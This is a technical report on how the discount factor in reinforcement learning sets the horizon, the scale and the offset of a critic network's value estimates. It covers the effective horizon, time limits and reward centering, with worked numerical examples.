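# How the discount factor shapes learned value estimates

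## What a critic predicts and where the discount enters

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment. At each step it receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. A policy may involve chance. For example, the agent might go left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time in the same state. In chess, the state is the position, the actions are the legal moves, and a natural reward is 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every earlier move.

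As the chess case shows, the reward for a single move usually carries little information, because most of what matters comes later. Many agents therefore include a critic, a neural network that estimates future reward as a single number. That number depends on the discount factor γ (gamma), which the designers set between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

### Return and value

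The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, each multiplied by its discount weight. A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ, so the reward for the current action counts in full, the next one counts γ times its size, the one after that γ² times:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the rewards are 2, 0 and 10, the return is 10.1 at γ = 0.9 and 4.5 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 it is 2, since only the immediate reward counts.

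Some tasks break up into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, which end in a terminal state after which no more reward arrives. Other tasks, like running a chemical plant, have no natural end. A finite episode has a finite sum of rewards even at γ = 1, but in an endless task the undiscounted sum can grow without limit. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), setting γ below 1 keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded. It also puts more weight on early rewards, which generally pushes the agent to reach its goals sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get there and 0.84 if it needs 17.

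The return can vary from run to run because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, so a critic estimates its expected value. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s, even if the policy would not have picked it, and then follows the policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each one in s. Both values depend on the policy as well as the state, so the same chess position has a higher value for a grandmaster than for a beginner.

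From the definition of the return it follows that today's return equals today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's return. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over everything that chance may decide. The equation replaces a sum over the whole future with a relation between neighbouring states. If the values of all the next states are right, one step of arithmetic gives the value of this one.

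### How the discount gets into the network

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into a training rule. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r. The algorithm runs the critic on both states to get V(s) and V(s′), then computes a target, which is r + γV(s′), or just r if the episode has ended. The difference between the target and V(s) is the TD error, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to move V(s) slightly towards the target.

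Suppose the critic values s at 40 and s′ at 45, and the reward was 1. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 44.55 = 45.55, so the critic's estimate for s is 5.55 below the target. With γ = 0.9, the target is 41.5 and the error is only 1.5. Over many such updates, the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards from state to state and is multiplied by γ at each step. This produces the weight γᵗ, although the one-step algorithm never computes a power of γ.

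An older and simpler way to train a critic is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards, and use that sum as the target, so γ enters through the target here too. In both methods, the network's input is a state, or a state and an action, and does not include γ. Two critics with the same architecture, one trained at 0.9 and the other at 0.99, differ only in the values of their weights, none of which is γ itself, so someone who has the network but not the training code cannot look γ up. A few designs are exceptions. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, mention two, Horde and γ-nets, which take the discount as an input so that a user can query the same system at several timescales.

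Agents use the critic in different ways. In Q-learning, the critic estimates Q, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves to explore. The training target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state, so the estimates approach the values of the best policy rather than those of the policy that gathered the data. Because the agent chooses actions using these estimates, γ also affects what it does. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later, a well-trained Q-learning agent takes the 1 at γ = 0.9, where the later reward is worth 0.70, and waits at γ = 0.99, where it is worth 1.81.

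In actor-critic methods, the actor is a network that holds the policy and gives a probability for each action. The critic usually estimates V for the actor's current policy. After each step, the algorithm makes the action just taken more likely if the TD error is positive, meaning the step went better than the critic estimated, and less likely if the error is negative. Because the TD error depends on the discount factor, the discount also affects the actor. After training, the actor can run alone, and the critic is useful mostly for estimating how much reward the agent could expect from its situation.

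### A weight on delay, or a chance of survival

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out the two standard reasons for making later rewards count for less.

One reason to discount future rewards is that a person may prefer to have things sooner, and money paid next year buys less than money paid today. In economic terms, (1−γ)/γ is an interest rate, about 1% per step at γ = 0.99.

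The other answer is that the agent may not survive to receive later rewards. Suppose an agent does not discount, but dies with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever it does. It is certain to receive the first reward, and it survives to receive the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and the one t steps away with probability γᵗ. Its expected total undiscounted reward therefore equals the discounted value of an agent that never dies. Dewanto and Gallagher state this identity, which they take from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, the mathematical models behind most of reinforcement learning.

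The Bellman equation can be read the same way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the value of a state as a weighted sum of two cases. The episode stops with probability 1−γ, and the agent gets only r. Otherwise it continues, and the agent gets r + V(s′). Multiplying out (1−γ)r + γ(r + V(s′)) gives the familiar target, r + γV(s′).

This holds even if nothing in the environment can die. A game may run for a thousand steps in every training episode while the critic's values are those of an agent with a 1% risk of death at each step. The equivalence does require the risk to be the same everywhere, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on the state or the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) deals with such a case, in which an outside party, such as a human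 supervisor, may end the episode early as the agent's costs accumulate. In that setting, the probability of not being stopped, which varies with the accumulated cost, replaces the fixed discount. Fedus and colleagues add that the constant risk must also be known exactly for one fixed γ to match it, and that uncertainty about the risk leads to discount curves of other shapes, including hyperbolic ones.

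One practical use of the survival reading is in keeping agents safe. Requiring an agent to stay within safety limits at every future step imposes infinitely many requirements, one per step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces them with a single requirement that the agent still be safe at a randomly drawn step, where step t is drawn with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. This is much easier to handle but weaker, because it gives little weight to the far future. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to stay safe for 300 steps and certain to fail right after still meets a requirement to be safe at the drawn step with 95% probability.

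Under both readings, γ is a fact about the task. This is sometimes true, as when there is a real interest rate or a real chance that somebody switches the robot off. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish such tasks from those with no built-in discounting, where γ is an artificial addition. Many video games have no built-in discounting, so researchers have to choose γ. Fedus and colleagues note that researchers have come to treat it as a hyperparameter, a setting they adjust to improve training, like the learning rate.

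The training discount is the factor used in the learning algorithm, while the evaluation discount, often 1, is the factor used in the final measure of the agent's performance. The two may differ on purpose. In some experiments in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents trained at γ = 0.99 although the real aim was the undiscounted probability of success. This mismatch doesn't change which strategy is best when all episodes have the same length, but it favours early success when episodes can end early.

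### One output, many futures

Suppose a critic trained with γ = 0.99 correctly estimates a state's value as 50. What rewards can the agent expect from that state?

A critic that outputs 50 with γ = 0.99 may be predicting a steady income. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that when the same reward R arrives at every step forever, the return is a geometric series that sums to R/(1−γ), so a reward of 0.5 per step gives 0.5/0.01 = 50. The same output also fits a future in which the agent gets nothing for 69 steps and then a single reward of 100, because 0.99 to the power 69 is almost exactly one half. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, the agent has about an even chance of living long enough to collect the 100. An immediate coin toss for 100 or nothing is also worth 50.

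Changing the discount while leaving these futures as they are pulls them apart:

| What lies ahead | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every step, forever | 5 | 50 | infinite |
| A single reward of 100, 69 steps away | about 0.07 | about 50 | 100 |
| An even chance of 100 at once, otherwise nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At γ = 0.9, the steady income is worth about seventy times as much as the distant prize, which is worth almost nothing. Discounting at this rate is equivalent to giving the agent a 0.1 probability of dying at each step, and such an agent reaches the prize about 7 times in 10,000. The coin toss is worth the same in every column because its payoff is not delayed.

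If the observer has the discount wrong and the critic's γ is actually 0.9, the same output of 50 means a reward of 5 per step, ten times the earlier figure, or a single reward of 100 less than seven steps away. Someone who doesn't know γ can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about both how much reward the agent expects per step and how long it has to wait for a single reward.

A critic's output depends on the rewards, the dynamics of the environment (the coin toss, or the 69 steps of road before the prize), the policy that determines whether the agent goes down that road, and the discount. This report focuses on the discount because it is a single number that the designers set and it affects every value the critic learns.

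## How the discount sets the horizon

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a critic's horizon about ten times as long. This difference is easier to see when γ is converted into a number of steps.

### From γ to a number of steps

The usual conversion is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is the sum of all the weights in the return:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ)

Let S be the sum of the discount weights 1, γ, γ², and so on. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, so a constant reward has the same value as 100 undiscounted steps of it. The sum therefore also determines how large a critic's outputs can become. If γ is interpreted as the probability that the agent survives each step, the agent collects 100 rewards on average.

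The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γᵗ = 0.5 gives t = ln(0.5)/ln γ, which is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. For γ close to 1, the half-life is roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon.

The weights from step k onwards add up to γᵏ/(1−γ), which is a fraction γᵏ of the total weight, 1/(1−γ).

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight beyond 100 steps | Weight beyond 1,000 steps |
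|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.003% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 2,310 | 97% | 74% |

The weights on future rewards fade smoothly, with no cutoff at the horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. Over a third of the total weight lies beyond it. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 300 steps away, or three horizons, still adds about 5 to the value. Fedus and colleagues accordingly describe the agent as neglecting only rewards far beyond the effective horizon.

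Theorists who need a firm cutoff first choose how much of the weight to ignore. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the number of steps needed to include all but a share ε of the weight. Under exponential discounting, this is ln ε/ln γ, rounded up. Capturing 99% of the weight at γ = 0.99 takes 459 steps, more than four times the usual figure. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same kind of horizon to bound the error from cutting off the return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is multiplied by 1−γ, dropping everything past the ε-effective horizon changes the return by at most ε.

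*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses the term "effective horizon" for a different quantity. There it means roughly the number of steps of lookahead search needed to find the best action when the positions at the end of the search are scored by playing randomly from them.

### From steps to seconds

A step is one decision by the agent, and its duration depends on the set-up. If each step lasts Δt seconds, the effective horizon is Δt/(1−γ) seconds.

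*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the standard software for agents that play Atari games, which runs at 60 frames a second in real time. Agents commonly choose an action only every fourth frame and repeat it in between, a practice called frame skip or action repeat. Such an agent makes 15 decisions a second, so at γ = 0.99 its effective horizon of 100 steps lasts 6.7 seconds and its half-life is 4.6 seconds. At γ = 0.999, the horizon is 67 seconds and the half-life is 46 seconds.

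If the designers let the agent act on every frame and left γ at 0.99, the horizon would shrink to 100 frames, or 1.7 seconds. To keep the original horizon in seconds, they would have to replace γ with its fourth root, about 0.9975. *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in the other direction. When an agent repeats each action for k steps, the discount per decision becomes γᵏ.

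Two agents with the same γ can therefore have very different horizons in seconds. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) uses a robot controlled 50 times a second, so γ = 0.98 corresponds to about one second and γ = 0.8 to a tenth of a second. OpenAI (2018) trained OpenAI Five, a team of agents that plays the video game Dota 2, on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. At γ = 0.99, the horizon would be 2 seconds for the robot, 6.7 for the Atari agent and 13.3 for the Dota agents.

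Agents that act at different rates can also look equally far ahead in time with different discount factors. OpenAI reports a half-life of 46 seconds at γ = 0.998 in Dota, while an Atari agent making 15 decisions a second needs γ = 0.999 for the same half-life. OpenAI later raised γ to 0.9997 in the Dota training run, which gave a half-life of five minutes.

Figures in seconds can't be compared directly when sources use different measures. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper on the same project, gives effective horizons rather than half-lives, and its baseline of 180 seconds corresponds to a half-life of about 125 seconds. When the team resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate rose with diminishing gains up to the longest horizon they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

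In robotics and physical simulation, time is continuous and designers choose the length of the time step. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, point out that shortening the step at a fixed γ makes an agent more short-sighted in real time. They instead discount each step by γ to the power δt, where δt is the length of the step and γ is now the discount per unit of time. This keeps the horizon steady, but an action held for a hundredth of a second still has little effect on the total return. The Q values of different actions therefore become nearly equal, and small errors in the critic can reverse their order. In their experiments, standard Q-learning methods failed at small time steps even with the corrected discount.

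Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, met the same issue in a simulated rocket engine. They fixed a horizon of T time units and set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time per action. With T = 10, γ ranged from 0.975 at Δt = 0.25 to 0.2 at Δt = 8, and the agents trained better than with one fixed γ. The horizon contained 40 decisions at the shortest Δt and about one at the longest. More decisions make it harder to tell which one caused a later reward.

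Some designers tie the horizon to the length of an episode. *XQCfD* (2026) sets the horizon to a fifth of the episode length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. A 500-step episode therefore has a horizon of 100 steps, which gives γ = 0.99.

### How γ changes the preferred action

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 in 2 steps or a reward of 3 in 12 steps, but not both. The early reward is worth γ² and the late one 3γ¹². These are equal when 3γ¹⁰ = 1, which gives γ ≈ 0.896. The agent should take the early reward if γ is below that value and wait for the late one if γ is above it. At γ = 0.85, the early reward is worth 0.72 and the late one 0.43. At γ = 0.99, the early reward is worth 0.98 and the late one 2.66.

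At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, yet the agent still waits for a reward 12 steps away. That reward is large enough to make up for its lower weight, so its discounted value is 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the earlier reward.

Only the ratio of the rewards and the 10 steps between them matter here. Moving both rewards another 100 steps away multiplies both values by γ¹⁰⁰, which doesn't change which choice is better. In practice the agent's choice may still change, because at γ = 0.9 the difference between the two values drops from 0.04 to about a millionth, far less than a typical network's error.

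Raising γ doesn't always favour the option with the later reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which turning left gives a reward of 10 at once, while turning right gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². The agent turns left when γ is low, because the 50 counts for too little, and also when γ is high, because the loss then cancels most of the gain. It turns right only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, where the 50 counts for enough and the loss one step later counts for clearly less.

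The best γ also depends on the layout of the task. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards scattered around two centres in a grid, using ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. When the rewards lay close to the centres, agents did best at γ = 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, the best γ was 0.969, a horizon of about 32 steps. In another task, with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

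### The ramp towards a reward

When an agent is d steps away from the only reward on its path, R, the value of its state is V = γᵈR. Each step towards the reward multiplies V by 1/γ, which is a rise of about 1% at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.9. With a reward of 100 and γ = 0.99, V is 0.7 at a distance of 500 steps, 4.9 at 300, 37 at 100 and 90 at 10. Half of the increase happens in the last 69 steps.

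Suppose the Atari agent, with γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, is one minute away from a reward of 100. The correct value is 0.012. Fifty seconds later it is 22, and it then climbs steeply to 100. A critic that predicts these values is right all along, though an observer can easily misread the curve as showing that it detected the reward only in the last few seconds. On the ramp, r is 0 and γV(s′) equals V(s), so the TD error is zero at every step and the critic's estimates need no correction.

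V changes by a different factor when the agent learns whether it can reach the reward. Suppose a door on the path opens half the time, and the reward is out of reach if it stays shut. When the door opens, V grows by a factor of 2/γ instead of the usual 1/γ, and when it stays shut, V falls to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, V still grows by a factor of 1/γ, as the Bellman equation requires when there is no immediate reward. An observer who knows γ can therefore tell a change in the agent's prospects from the growth that comes with getting closer to the reward. An observer who doesn't know γ may be able to estimate it from how fast V grows while the agent's prospects stay the same.

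A low early value is not evidence that the critic has learned about the reward. A network with a typical error of 0.1 cannot reliably distinguish 0.012 from zero, so one minute before the reward, a well-trained critic and one that has never encountered the reward give much the same output. At γ = 0.999, the correct value at that point would be 41, and the two critics would be easy to tell apart.

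### Endings and time limits

The effective horizon assumes that rewards can go on forever. If the episode ends after n more steps, the weights add up to only (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, that sum is 63 with 100 steps left and 9.6 with 10 left, compared with 100 if the episode never ends. With a steady positive reward, V therefore falls as the end approaches.

An episode may end because the agent has failed, as when a robot falls over, or because engineers reset the simulation after a fixed time to give the agent more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the training target should treat these cases differently. The target should be the usual r alone after a true termination, but remain r + γV(s′) after an artificial time limit, because the task would have continued. Using r in both cases, which they call a common mistake,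 trains the critic as if no reward could follow the reset state.

Treating a time limit as a terminal state shortens the horizon. If the agent's input does not include a clock, it cannot tell how close the limit is, so the reset looks like random termination. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent that stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps, which makes the apparent chance of termination 1/T per step. The average target is then r + γ(1−1/T)V(s′). With γ = 0.99 and T = 200, the critic behaves as if γ were 0.985, and its horizon drops from 100 steps to 67. The apparent chance of termination also depends on the policy, since episodes never end in that state if the agent always leaves it at once.

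In a small grid world with goals worth 50 and 20 and a limit of three steps, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent trained the usual way always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. With the corrected target, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal, which is the right policy if the limit is artificial. A simulated one-legged robot, trained with the corrected target in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

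When the time limit is a real part of the task, including the remaining time in the agent's input solves the problem. On a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, the critic with this input learned that value falls as time runs out, while the standard critic learned a roughly constant average. Including the remaining time can also change behaviour near the end of an episode. In 300-step episodes, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance and made it fall when falling no longer mattered.

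In the many Atari games that give the player several lives, some researchers end the training episode whenever the agent loses one, which also shortens the horizon. The critic then predicts only the points the agent will score before its next death, whatever γ is. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, follows that advice in its default settings. Ending episodes at each lost life improves scores in some of the simpler games but lowers them in others, where the agent cannot learn how much losing a life reduces its later score.

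## How the discount sets the size of the output

If rewards never exceed R_max in magnitude, correct values never exceed R_max/(1−γ) in magnitude, because the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ). With rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A value reaches the limit only if the agent receives the largest possible reward at every step forever. Most agents receive much less, but in an endless task their values still grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), unless their average reward is about zero.

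### The offset and the differential value

Consider a policy in an endless task, and let r̄ be its average reward, the mean reward per step that it earns in the long run. Each future reward equals r̄ plus some deviation. The r̄ parts, discounted and summed, come to r̄/(1−γ) from every state. The deviations depend on where the agent starts, but they largely cancel over time, so their sum stays finite even without discounting. The value therefore splits into three terms:

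V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s)

All states share the offset r̄/(1−γ). The differential value h(s) is the undiscounted sum of the deviations, which is how much more total reward the state leads to than the average rate would give. The error term e(s) arises because the critic discounts the deviations while h(s) does not, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Laurent-series decomposition and traces it to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell.

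Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, A and B, and receives a reward of 0 when it leaves A and 2 when it leaves B. Its average reward per step is 1. The Bellman equation gives V(A) = γV(B) and V(B) = 2 + γV(A), so V(B) = 2/(1−γ²) and V(A) = 2γ/(1−γ²).

| γ | V(A) | V(B) | Shared offset | V(B) − V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.47 | 10.53 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 99.50 | 100.50 | 100 | 1.005 |
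| 0.999 | 999.50 | 1,000.50 | 1,000 | 1.0005 |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the offset by ten, while the difference between the states barely changes. The differential values are −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Starting from B, the deviations are +1, −1, +1, −1, ..., so their running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. In such cases, h(s) is the average of the running totals.

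Naik and colleagues use a similar loop of three states, with a reward of 3 on leaving the first state and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is again 1. The values of the three states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96 at γ = 0.9, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting the offset leaves 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04 at γ = 0.9, and 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 at γ = 0.99, close to the differential values of 1, −1 and 0.

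### When states do not share an offset

The offset is the same for every state only if the policy gets the same long-run average reward wherever it starts. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, state this condition as a "single recurrent class", meaning that the agent always ends up in the same set of states and keeps returning to all of them. Suppose instead that the agent goes through one of two doors, which lock behind it, into a room where the reward is 1 per step or a room where it is 3. The rooms' values are 100 and 300 at γ = 0.99, and 1,000 and 3,000 at γ = 0.999, so the difference between the rooms grows tenfold, just as the values do.

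Even when all states share one offset, the differences between their values stay nearly constant as γ rises only once the horizon is long compared with the time the rewards take to even out. If the two-state loop is lengthened so that the agent gets 0 per step for 1,000 steps and then 2 per step for 1,000 steps, the value at the start of the rewarded stretch exceeds the value at the start of the unrewarded one by about 20 at γ = 0.9, 200 at γ = 0.99 and 925 at γ = 0.999. The difference approaches its limit of 1,000 only at still higher discount factors. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is about ten steps, so the rewards in one stretch have practically no effect on the value at the start of the other, and the error term is almost as large as the differential value.

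### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task raises the average reward by c and every value by c/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, adding 5 to every reward raises every value by 500. The increase is the same for every policy and every state, so the best policy does not change.

Adding a constant c to every reward can change which policy is best when episodes can end. It changes the return of an n-step episode by c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which depends on n, so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so every policy is equally good. Adding 2 makes it best never to reach the goal.

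Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning, runs into the same difficulty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in episodic tasks, guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged depend on how the algorithm treats terminal states. For a constant shift of c, the designers could give the agent an extra γc/(1−γ) on the last step, which is the discounted value of the shifts it would have received had the episode continued forever. Every episode's return then rises by exactly c/(1−γ), however long the episode lasts.

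### Reward centering

A large offset makes learning harder. In the two-state loop at γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the network's output is about 1, as large as the difference between the two states' values. TD learning also builds up the offset slowly, because each target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, which usually starts near zero. At γ = 0.999, even if the algorithm set every value exactly to its target on each pass through the states, it would have only 63% of the offset after 1,000 passes.

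Naik and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward before the critic learns from it, which they call reward centering. The TD error becomes

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the critic learns the value without its offset. In the simple version of the method, R̄ is a running average of the rewards the agent has received. If R̄ is too low by k, every value keeps an offset of k/(1−γ). Ordinary TD learning is the case in which R̄ stays at zero and the whole offset remains.

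A running average of rewards estimates the average reward of the policy that gathers the data, which may differ from the policy whose values the critic should learn. Naik and colleagues used a row of seven states and had the critic learn the values of a policy that moves left or right with equal probability and earns an average of 0.25 per step. When the agent gathered data by going right 70% of the time, the running average settled near 0.5, about 0.25 too high. At γ = 0.99, that error lowers every value by about 25.

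Their second version, value-based centering, adds ηαδ to R̄ after each step, where δ is the TD error, α is the critic's learning rate and η is another constant. If the TD errors are positive on average, R̄ goes up, which brings later errors down. In the seven-state test, this version came much closer to 0.25.

The method does not generally find the exact average reward, because the Bellman equation still holds if all values rise by k/(1−γ) and R̄ falls by k. *Bellman error centering* (2025) argues that value-based centering subtracts the average TD error, computed without R̄, rather than the average reward. When the agent learns about the policy it is following, this average TD error is r̄ minus (1−γ) times the average value, so it equals r̄ only if the values average zero. Naik and colleagues work out a special case for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for each pair of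 state and action. If the policy visits all n pairs equally often, R̄ converges to ηn/(1−γ+ηn) times the true average reward, which is 99.9% of it with 100 pairs, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

The method was tested on a queue in which jobs arrive with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The agent accepts or rejects each job depending on how many servers are free. The table shows the size of the learned values in the states the agent visited late in training.

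| γ | Centered | Uncentered | Uncentered × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 26.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 268 | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 1,434 | 1.4 |

The last column converts the uncentered values into a reward per step, which is between 2.4 and 2.7 for the first four discounts but only 1.4 at γ = 0.999. If the agent earned about 2.7 per step there too, the offset would be near 2,700. The critic probably had not finished learning that offset in 80,000 training steps.

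Centered Q-learning did at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor, and its performance kept improving up to γ = 1, while ordinary Q-learning got worse at high discount factors. Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all the queue's rewards. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but ordinary Q-learning learned at very different rates across them, while centered Q-learning learned about equally well in each. In a game of catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning did well even at high discount factors, but its performance varied widely with γ once the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward.

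### Tests on larger tasks

Wan and colleagues tested value-based centering with five standard deep-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN). They used 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games, all changed so that rewards after a reset still count. The averages below are gains in reward per step, as a percentage of the uncentered algorithm's improvement over a random policy. The middle column leaves out Swimmer, where the uncentered algorithms did so badly that the percentages became very large.

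| Algorithm | Robot tasks | Robot tasks without Swimmer | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% | not tested |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% | not tested |
| SAC | 158% | 7% | 22% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% | 19% |
| DQN | not tested | not tested | 11% |

SAC's 158% gain comes almost entirely from a 2,273% gain on Swimmer. Results also varied between the Atari games, with PPO gaining 78% on BeamRider and losing 14% on Seaquest.

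Centering helped most clearly where the offset was large. On Humanoid, a walking task that resets the robot when it falls, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the four robot-control algorithms' advantage over a random policy by 42% to 75% without centering and by 3% to 13% with it. Adding 100 to every reward made several uncentered agents perform worse than random. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the same addition reduced the uncentered algorithms' advantage by 55% to 96%, while the centered algorithms' advantage changed by less than 5%.

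Centering removes the offset but not the other difficulties of a long horizon. In several tasks without resets, performance still fell sharply at high γ, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also found declines in some tasks with the simple version.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) found a weakness in how deep networks estimate R̄. In a table, an update changes a value by exactly α times the TD error, and the proof that value-based centering works relies on this. In a network, the same weights affect many states, so the output changes by a different amount. Rojas and Lee therefore update R̄ using the actual change in the output. In Atari Pong, the usual version stayed stable but scored lower than theirs. In a related method that doesn't discount, the usual update could make R̄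 diverge on Breakout.

Researchers have also begun adapting the method to other settings. *ReBound* (2026) uses it for a driving agent that keeps learning through collisions. When a recovery takes L steps, the algorithm subtracts (1−γᴸ)/(1−γ) times the average reward, since the agent would otherwise have received L discounted rewards. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods For Episodic Problems* (de Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) proposes a generalization for tasks that end, where ordinary centering can change the best policy.

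### Reading values that contain an offset

A difference between two critics' raw outputs may reflect only their discounts. In the two-state loop, the worse state has a value of 99.50 at γ = 0.99, while the better state has a value of 10.53 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the full difference between the better and worse states is a drop from 100.50 to 99.50, which is small enough to look like noise.

The sign of an output can mislead too. In a pendulum task that Naik and colleagues used, the reward is a penalty for the angle from upright, so even a good state has a negative value.

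In an endless task with one shared offset, an observer can remove the offset without knowing γ. If the critic is accurate, its average output, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, is exactly r̄/(1−γ) at any discount. Subtracting that average from each output shows how much better or worse than usual that state is. If γ is known, multiplying the average by 1−γ gives the average reward per step. The bias of the output layer, a constant that the network adds to every output, is a less reliable measure of the offset. Naik and colleagues point out that the two generally differ because the bias's final value depends on the layer's other inputs.

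The usual way to compare actions is by their advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Both terms contain the same offset, which cancels, so centering leaves the advantage unchanged. The advantage can still depend on γ, because actions may bring rewards at different times or, as with the two locked rooms, lead to different long-run average rewards.

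If the designers trained the critic with centering, its outputs already lack most of the offset, so the observer also needs R̄ to work out how much reward the agent expects. Naik and colleagues point out that adding R̄/(1−γ′) to the centered value roughly converts it to the value at a new discount γ′. For state B in the two-state loop, the centered value at γ = 0.9 is 0.53, so the estimate at γ′ = 0.99 is 100.53, compared with the true 100.50. At the start of the rich stretch in the 2,000-step loop, the same conversion gives 110 instead of 200, because a critic trained at γ = 0.9 has learned nothing about how long the stretch lasts.

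## Rescaling and normalization of critic outputs

Reward centering subtracts an offset from the values the critic learns. Many designers also rescale or clip these values, so the network's raw output is no longer in the same units as the reward. An observer has to undo these changes, where possible, before using γ to infer future rewards.

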